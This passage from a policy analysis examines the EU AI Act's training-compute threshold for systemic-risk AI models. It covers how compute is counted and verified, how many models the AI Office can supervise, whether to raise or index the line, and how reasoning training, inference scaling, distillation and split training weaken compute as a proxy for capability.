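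For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 11 weeks for a cluster of 16,384 chips, the number Meta used. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the middle of the typical range:

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilisation is the uncertain part of this estimate. At 20% the total would be 2.2 × 10^25, and at 60% it would be 6.6 × 10^25. An outsider can look up a chip's speed on a data sheet, but would need the company's logs to see how well it used the chips.

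These figures are all well above 10^25, so the choice of method makes no legal difference for Llama. It can make a difference for models closer to the line. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most about a factor of two, even when someone has to guess a few of the inputs. Their comparison of 23 models found an average gap of 1.4 times with a standard deviation of 0.68, which suggests that some pairs differed by more than a factor of two. If one method puts a model between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, the other could put it on the opposite side of the line.

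To deal with this, they recommend that providers report both counts and that the regulator average them. The main text of the study specifies the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two counts' product. Its annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the counts differ. For a model with a hardware count of 1.3 × 10^25 and a parameter count of 0.8 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, so the model would fall under the rule only if the regulator used the geometric mean.

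The Commission requires only one count. A provider may use any method if, in its own best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. It must report the result to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. A provider that estimates its model's training compute at 8 × 10^24 could therefore be within the permitted error even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. Any firm in that position would prefer the lower number, and the AI Office would struggle to prove bad faith.

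Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because compute thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by factors of ten. That seems right for the system as a whole, but the 10^25 threshold is less clear-cut than it looks in the statute.

### What goes into the total

To use either formula, someone must first decide which computation to count. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the total covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training (the long main run), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

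Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test. Computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on the result. The search counts because the positions it produced were useful mainly to that program at that point in its training.

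| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training models that are later merged | Count a shared base once, then each model's extra training | Count |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out if all they contributed was lessons for staff |
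| Training reward models and similar helpers | Usually leave out | Leave out |

The biggest disagreement is over synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has generated. Erben and colleagues think it resembles any other data set because a company can store it, reuse it and train quite different models on it. They also doubt that an auditor could tell which model had produced it. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, and the European Commission followed the recital. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

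Counting the compute used to generate training data can decide whether the Act's heaviest duties apply. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. A developer that keeps one sample in ten therefore spends about 20 operations per parameter on generation for each token it keeps. Suppose a training run takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and a quarter of its data came from a model of the same size in this way. The rule that Erben and colleagues proposed leaves the total at 6 × 10^24. The Commission's rule adds another 5 × 10^24 for generating the data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and puts the model over the line.

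The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish them from the rest of the internet. This is sensible, but a company could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, if it accepted that rivals could use them. Private data bought from someone else are harder to count because the buyer may not know how much compute went into them. UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers for training chatbots, drew on 17 models, and the compute used for many of them was undisclosed. The compute behind a private data set built the same way would be almost impossible to count properly.

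In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model's count excludes the compute used to train the larger model, however much the smaller one gains from that training. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the larger model uses to generate answers for the smaller one when those answers guide training directly, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data appears to cover that compute too.

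Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one. Both sets of rules count the training of the components, but they differ on a related technique, in which a developer builds one large model from existing models that serve as specialised "experts". Erben and colleagues would count only the component with the most compute, though they concede that this could let a company hide some of the total. The Commission counts the training behind all the existing parameters. If a developer combined ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, the count would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP under Erben and colleagues' approach and 9 × 10^25 under the Commission's.

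Neither approach counts failed experiments, but the Commission's version takes some care to apply. Rejected samples count if the developer used other samples from the same batch, but a failed data-generation experiment doesn't count if the developer discards all its output. The same chips may run experiments one week and the final training the next, so a log of chip use can't separate the two. The provider's own staff will have to label each job.

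Erben and colleagues proposed exempting providers from tracking small items that together make up less than 20% of the total. For example, one late stage of training for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for Llama itself. The Commission has no such exemption, but its 30% margin has much the same effect for items that small.

### When a modified model counts as new

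Companies keep training their models after release, so the Commission also had to decide when one model ends and another begins. It treats everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP will therefore cross the line if its provider later adds 3 × 10^24 of further training. A company that updates a systemic-risk model every month presumably doesn't have to notify the Commission of a new model each time, which saves work for both.

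A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, and the company that modified it has to notify the Commission. California's SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission preferred a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

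A modifier can apply this rule only if it knows the original figure or can estimate it. If it can't, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model as large as Llama therefore falls under the rule only if the original developer kept its compute figure secret. This anomaly hardly matters for now, because the Commission expects few modifications to reach a third of the original compute.

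### Checking a declared figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them. The AI Office needs to be able to confirm the figures that providers declare and to find models that nobody has declared.

The easiest way to check a declared figure is to compare the hardware-based and parameter-based counts of training compute. The legal basis for this is solid, because Article 53 obliges providers to document the compute, training time, design and energy use of their models, and Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents. An official with both sets of inputs needs only simple arithmetic and perhaps a day or two of reading.

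But the check catches only large understatements. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap as evidence of a breach when it exceeds a factor of ten. A provider that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would pass. The provider also supplies all the inputs, so it can make them agree. Energy records would help if they came from the electricity supplier. Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours, at the 700 watts listed on its model card, imply about 22 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, and a discrepancy of several gigawatt-hours would be difficult to explain.

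Cloud providers' records are better evidence because, like an employer's wage report, they come from a third party. Providers already record how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected, because they need this information for billing. Ansari rates this method as ready to use. Software that classifies computing jobs from their power and network patterns has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work.

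A cloud company's records of a customer's chip use give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other things. The records are also less informative if the customer splits the work between several cloud companies. No such records exist for Llama, because Meta used its own machines.

The larger obstacle is legal. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission any authority over cloud providers' data, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm the figure. This would suit honest firms that want to settle a doubt quickly. If most firms did it, the AI Office could also use refusals to decide which firms to examine.

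Chips that count their own operations would make much of this unnecessary. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but they were designed for debugging and a determined owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Looking for models nobody declared

The AI Office's search for unreported models is easier in one respect than the one American officials faced under Biden's order, which covered models from the planning stage whether or not the company meant to sell them. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and most of those are on public sale, so officials can start with a list of products and check which ones have no notification. Models that a company uses only internally won't be on that list, but they can still count as being on the market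 if the company needs them to provide a product or service to others.

The next step is to pick out products that probably crossed the line, which Erben and colleagues propose doing from test results. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an official can roughly estimate a model's training compute from its scores and question any provider whose model does much better than its declared compute would suggest. Officials need no special power to test a product that anyone can buy, and since August 2026 Article 92 has also let the Commission evaluate models directly.

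A regulator can afford to use this method on every prominent model, but it can't prove that a developer cheated on the count. A model may do unusually well because its developer cheated, had better data or found a more efficient way to train. As training methods improve, a growing number of honest firms will look suspicious. The scores are best used to decide which developers to ask for documents.

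A regulator could also keep a register of large computing clusters to see who has enough chips to reach the line. Erben and colleagues suggest the cluster reports in Biden's order as a model, but the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would be far too high for the EU. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, while Meta trained Llama on 16,384. At 40% utilisation, Meta's cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days. Even 2,048 chips of that speed, the number the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, would take less than five months. A European register would therefore have to include many fairly ordinary clusters, and most of their owners would have no training run above the line to declare.

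The AI Office can compile some of this from public sources, since companies often announce their chip purchases. The EU would probably need new legislation to make cluster owners or chip sellers report, or to make cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks do under money-laundering rules. These duties would again be hard to enforce abroad. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and tracking energy use, but would keep such intrusive methods for suspected persistent fraud. Power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often tracking it would raise a false alarm.

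The remaining source is people who know what happened. An engineer can report that a run never appeared in the accounts, or that managers labelled part of the final training as an experiment. None of the technical methods can reveal that kind of mislabelling. Article 87 of the Act already provides a legal basis for such reports by applying the EU's 2019 directive on protecting whistleblowers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that the Commission has since opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers, along with complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on others' models. The protection is probably weakest for the engineers the AI Office most needs to hear from, since many of those who train the largest models work in the United States for American employers.

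The workable routine for the AI Office as it stands is to screen products by their test scores, request both counts from any provider that looks doubtful, and follow up on tips. Each step uses powers the Commission already has and takes little staff time per case. This routine should expose a provider that fails to notify a prominent model trained with several times the threshold compute, but it is unlikely to catch a careful provider that understates its count by a third.

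### Notifications so far

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected providers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on that date to notify it within two weeks. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as a systemic-risk model. It could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, but can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

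The number of models that providers have notified is unclear. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Any count of notifications would be incomplete for now, because providers of models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

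Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Competitors have the expertise and motive to notice a missing model, and their help would use very few of the AI Office's resources.

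## How many models the EU can supervise, and where that puts the line

The Commission's list of systemic-risk models will grow every year if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, because developers keep using more compute for training. The AI Office has to supervise the providers of all those models with a small staff. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, largely for that reason.

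### Two forecasts and a count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each line. They start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate combines another researcher's forecast of 3.4 with the 6.3 seen in past training runs, with three times as much weight on the 3.4. They assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide it among models of different sizes in the proportions of recent years. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They draw random models of each size until the compute runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times.

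The table gives their median forecasts of all models released up to the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The intervals are wide partly because nobody knows how much of each year's compute the largest run will take. Kumar and Manning allow for a share from 5% to 50%, which means that the most developers who could train at that scale ranges from twenty down to two. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the intervals, but this was a lenient test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years.

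Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead bases its forecast on spending. It projects the size of the largest run from what companies will spend on the cluster, how much computing a dollar buys and how long the run lasts, then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest roughly as they have been in the past. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment in the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion, and rises to 528 if that investment reaches $1 trillion and many more companies compete.

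The two forecasts of 24 and about 30 models by the end of 2026 are close, but they aren't independent, since both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database covers models that are, for example, widely cited, widely used or expensive to train, so both forecasts probably miss some models. Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions as one if they share a main training run, which roughly matches the Commission's rule on updates.

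Kumar and Manning report that Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast of 45 but within the forecast interval.

The number under the AI Act will differ from any of these. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't cover models available only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones, and may not cover image and video generators. Companies that modify existing models could raise the number, but probably not by much.

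### What the AI Office has to work with

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in a parliamentary answer that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 staff. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives a combined total of 71 staff for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit.

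The AI Office is gaining staff, but slowly. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that it was adding 38 people. These are probably the roughly 40 contract posts that Politis says will become available during 2027. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Office, and the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate has become its chief scientific adviser.

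The AI Office's staff have a lot to do besides supervising the largest models. Recent amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, put the Office in charge of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI systems integrated into very large online platforms. In a report cited in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

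The AI Office has substantial legal powers. Besides requesting documents and evaluating models, it can now request access to a model's source code and, under Article 93, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but left these powers unchanged. Cornelißen points out that the Commission can also fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer, which gives companies a reason to be careful with the compute figures they declare.

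So far the AI Office has relied mainly on requests for information. According to Cornelißen, it sent the first ones in August to more than 30 providers, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with it. Mätzler reports that it also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from the same month in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and market removal where needed.

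A small office can sensibly start with a questionnaire. Writing one for 30 companies takes little longer than writing one for a single company, though somebody has to read all 30 sets of answers.

### The case for 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that the 10^25 threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose a systemic risk, and that a threshold of 10^26 would let the regulator concentrate its evaluators on a manageable number. They also asked the Commission how many models it could realistically evaluate in depth, because the best threshold depends partly on the answer.

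This rough estimate uses the earlier assumptions of 1,500 working hours per person per year and 3,000 hours per full evaluation. Forty people have 60,000 hours a year, enough for 20 evaluations if they do nothing else. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 during 2026 and about 17 above 10^26. On these figures, the safety unit could evaluate every new model above 10^26, with little time to spare, but not every new model above 10^25.

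The AI Act's wording also gives the proposal some support. Since the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 may no longer qualify on capability, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

But a fixed line at 10^26 wouldn't keep the number of models between 10 and 20 for long. It would have covered two models in April 2025, and on the median forecast it will cover more than 20 before the end of 2026. By the end of 2028 it would cover 81, slightly more than the 77 forecast above 10^25 for the end of 2026, so raising the line tenfold would delay the AI Office's having to supervise that many models by about two years.

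Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator that wants to keep covering a particular ability has to lower the line as training methods become more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for an ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which is just above the present line and far below the proposed one. Erben and colleagues also expect society to adapt, for example by using other AI models for defence, which might justify raising the line. Which way to move it depends on whether the regulator wants early notice of what the newest models can do or wants to oversee every model with a particular dangerous ability, a choice the paper leaves to policymakers.

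Even for the first aim, 10^26 now looks too high. Anthropic has said that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less compute than that. The proposal was reasonable in 2025, when the largest known training runs usually produced the most capable models. In late 2026, it would remove the presumption of systemic risk from some of the models the AI Office most needs to watch.

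### Fewer models or lighter duties

The staff shortage affects how well officials can supervise models much more than how many models the rules can cover. At 40 hours each, officials could confirm the compute figures for all 77 models forecast above 10^25 FLOP in about 3,100 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. But they need the 3,000-hour evaluations to find out whether a model is dangerous and whether its provider has dealt with the risks.

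Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate models but doesn't oblige it to evaluate each one. The office can select cases as a tax agency does when it requires everyone to file a return but audits only a few. Limited capacity is therefore a better reason to be selective about which models to examine than to release the others from their duties. A provider whose model drops below the line no longer has to assess systemic risks, protect the model against theft or report serious incidents under the Act's stricter rules. The provider does most of that work, so the public loses its benefits even if no official would have reviewed the results.

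A good argument for the shorter list, though, is that providers may take their duties less seriously if they learn that the AI Office rarely checks. The open letter in Uuk complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the Gujarat experiment showed how unreliable reports can become when nobody repeats the measurements. A regulator that examines 15 models out of 20 will probably get more honest filings than one that examines 15 out of 77. The shorter list would also spare the companies behind harmless models a considerable expense.

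Lighter duties for models between 10^25 and 10^26 would keep much of the benefit with less burden. The AI Act already has two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, while providers of systemic-risk models must also meet the stricter duties. A middle tier could require a provider to notify the Commission, secure the model, report incidents and file the results of a standard set of tests. Only worrying results would lead to a full risk assessment. This follows Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude proxy should trigger light duties. Heim also co-wrote the study that proposed 10^26.

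The Commission can't create such a tier alone. It can change the threshold, or add others, through a delegated act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it. But the duties are in the Act, so easing them for some models would take new legislation.

The AI Office can still vary how closely it supervises. Christoph explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice get more trust, while others can expect more requests for information. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, around 21 providers had signed by August 2026. The Office could also examine a company's safety process once and apply the findings to all the models that go through it. Neither method reduces the legal obligations of a company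 with an older, harmless model, so there is still a case for a middle tier.

### Letting the line move

A line that moves with the industry could keep the number of models covered steady. Erben and colleagues, for example, suggest setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Covering only models within about a factor of three of the largest run would bring in 6 to 8 a year, and widening that to a factor of about thirty would bring in 20 to 24. A regulator could choose the width its staff can handle, although the 90% intervals for the factor-of-ten version run from 6 to 35 models a year.

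This version is weak because one company can move the line for everyone. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the line rises to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 falls below it although it is as dangerous as before. The developer's own smaller models may fall below it too. Companies have a reason to understate their compute under a fixed line, but here the company with the largest run gains by overstating it. Doubling the declared figure doubles the line, and a regulator could not reliably catch a discrepancy of that size by comparing the hardware and parameter counts. A company could instead keep its largest run secret, which would leave the line lower and its rivals under stricter rules.

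Erben and colleagues also suggest using the overall trend among frontier models, which reduces the effect of any single false or unusual figure. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator keeps the line fixed for three months at a time, so that companies can plan training runs around it. Either version is easy to administer if the compute figures are reliable, but the line rises with the frontier even if society is no better protected.

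Scheduled reviews let officials take such things into account. Erben and colleagues recommend two a year, covering the number of models above the line, recent gains in capability and evidence of more efficient training. A company could game this schedule by keeping a run just under the line until the next review, or by postponing a release if it expects the line to rise. It could also lobby before each decision, since it would know when the decision was due. Two changes a year may be more than the procedure allows. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

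Erben and colleagues would combine the reviews with continuous assessment by an expert body such as the AI Office, which could call an extra review after an important development. This makes the timing harder to exploit, but it needs specialists all year round and gives companies less notice of changes to the rules. Companies could also influence the result through the evidence they supply, since they hold most of the data. Measuring efficiency gains is very expensive because researchers have to train models repeatedly with and without a particular improvement. A company that wanted a higher line could withhold evidence of how much it can now do with little compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might pay for some of these experiments themselves, which would add to the cost of staff.

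At its present size, the AI Office would probably do best with a formula based on several large training runs and a yearly review that can override it. Officials would then have to make a case only when they wanted to depart from the formula.

### Rebuttal above the line, designation below it

No compute line will sort every model correctly, so the AI Act allows exceptions in both directions. A provider can rebut the presumption for a model above the line, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b), using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's number of parameters, the size of its data set, the kinds of input and output it handles, its access to tools and its number of users. Erben and colleagues rely on this power to designate models when they argue that the threshold doesn't need to be perfect.

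Rebuttals will become more of a burden if the line stays at 10^25. When most models above it were near the frontier, few providers had good grounds for a rebuttal. If 77 models are above the line and only 20 are near the frontier, dozens of providers could have good grounds. If each dispute took officials 300 hours, including the draft decision and the provider's response, twenty disputes would take 6,000 hours, or four people's time for a year. The rebuttal workload is a better argument for a higher line than the number of evaluations, because the AI Office can choose which models to evaluate but has to answer every rebuttal.

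Designation needs more staff per model because the Commission itself has to show that the model qualifies. Officials must notice the model, gather evidence of its abilities or reach, and then defend their decision if the provider objects. Some of the criteria are easy to check. Under Annex XIII, for example, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But that criterion would miss a dangerous model with few customers, and officials would probably have to test such a model themselves. The scientific panel can help by alerting the AI Office to a model that worries its members.

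A provider can also ask the Commission to reassess a model's designation. Under Article 52, the provider must wait at least six months after the designation and give new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again six months later (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The wait prevents constant appeals, but a persistent provider could still require the Commission to review the same model twice a year.

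The line therefore determines who has to prove what a model can do. On the median forecasts, 53 models will lie between 10^25 and 10^26 at the end of 2026. If the line stays at 10^25, checking all 53 notifications at 40 hours each takes about 2,100 hours, and 20 rebuttals bring the total to roughly 8,100. If the line rises to 10^26, the AI Office saves those hours, but each designation that needs a full evaluation takes 3,000 hours, so three would use up the saving. An office with few staff has a reason to prefer the lower line, as long as it doesn't try to evaluate everything above it, but that choice puts a burden on the providers of harmless models.

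## Reasoning models, distillation and split training: how capability escapes a compute count

The EU's current threshold and the proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP both rest on the assumption that training compute roughly indicates what a model can do. In an article written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI thinks this assumption was reasonable when legislators drafted the AI Act. Pretraining then took 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model.

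The article describes three problems that have since grown. A FLOP of one kind of training can add far more capability than a FLOP of another. Developers also use compute for work that many counts leave out, such as training helper models. A model's practical capabilities also depend partly on the tools and computing time it gets after training.

A regulator needs to know whether the law leaves a computation out or officials can't see it, because better wording can fix an omission, but officials need evidence of hidden computation. The regulator also needs to know a firm's motive, since penalties for evasion won't deter a firm that uses less compute only to save money.

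### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learn this way to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and the same amount of further pretraining would barely have changed the scores. However, o1 also had an advantage because it used more compute to answer each question.

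Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds depends on compute predicting a model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text), and on that loss predicting ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. The test settings differed, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

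The European Commission counts reinforcement learning compute, but it gives every FLOP the same weight. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 8% to train it for reasoning, the total is about 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25, even if the model outperforms models well above the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, wanted the United States to count fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because they thought smaller amounts rarely create new general abilities. If the estimate for o1 is right, that rule would not have counted the training that made o1 a reasoning model.

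The Commission's compute count excludes the training of reward models, which developers often train separately to score the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers gave reward models part of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers have commercial reasons to do this work, since customers pay for models that solve harder problems.

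### More compute at the time of use

Running a trained model is called inference. Letting the model reason for longer or choose among many answers at this stage adds nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey that didn't compare US state laws, found that the EU AI Act, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code don't address inference. This is a gap in the definition, so perfect records of training wouldn't close it.

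Heim and Koessler allowed for gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually replaces about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Most abilities level off after that, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training.

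*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* offers a similar rule of thumb. If C is training compute and m is the multiple of normal inference compute, the model performs like one trained with

C × m^0.7

This gives about 6 × 10^26 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference compute. The two estimates aren't independent, since both draw on a 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote.

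Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested newer models with larger budgets. *More compute, more capability* reports the results on cybersecurity tasks, rated by how long a skilled person would need. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so exchange rates based on older models may be too low. But more compute helped little where models couldn't check their own work. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

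Companies sell longer reasoning because it gives better answers. Using it to avoid a threshold would be expensive for a popular product. Suppose a developer saves 10^26 FLOP in training but then uses 10^17 FLOP on each answer instead of 10^14. The extra compute would cancel the saving after about a billion answers. The expense is less reassuring about misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few very good answers.

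### Distillation and synthetic data

A distilled model's compute count excludes the training of its teacher, the larger model it imitates. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed to train a model by up to about tenfold. But some of their evidence comes from models about ten times smaller than their teachers, and these smaller models don't necessarily perform as well. In a comparison they cite of models with equal performance, distillation saved 60% of the compute. At that rate, a model distilled with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could perform as well as one trained without distillation on 10^25 FLOP.

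Companies mostly distil models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. But a company could train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it private and sell only a smaller model distilled from it that falls below. The teacher might still count as on the EU market if the company needed it to provide the product, but officials would first have to discover that it existed.

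Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. One is to cover any distilled model whose teacher is above the compute threshold. This works if the same company owns both models, but a developer that collects answers from a rival's chatbot may not know how much compute was used to train that chatbot. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Officials would then have to establish how each developer trained its model as well as how much compute it used.

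According to Epoch AI, the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, while Biden's order did not. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute, a share the article calls relatively extreme. Even at that share, counting the data would raise a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP only to 10^25. A regulator can learn little from the count about how good the data are.

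Developers use synthetic data partly because good human text is running short. They can also combine it with heavy inference. A model uses a lot of compute to find excellent answers, the developer trains a new model to give similar answers directly, and the cycle repeats. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes AlphaGo Zero's progress at Go this way and considers whether the same cycle could cause very rapid gains in general models. The EU's rule counts the compute used to generate private data during the cycle, but not necessarily all the compute used to train the earlier models.

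### Training split over many sites

Splitting a training run between data centres doesn't change its total compute, so the developer has the same duty to report it. But each data centre's operator sees only part of the run.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued in 2024 that a customer could avoid identity checks at data centres by splitting a training run into perhaps three or four parts, each below the limit. Biden's order had a similar weakness because it defined a reportable cluster as machines in one data centre. Four sites, each capable of 3 × 10^19 operations per second, would have been exempt from cluster reporting. Together, at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in 24 days.

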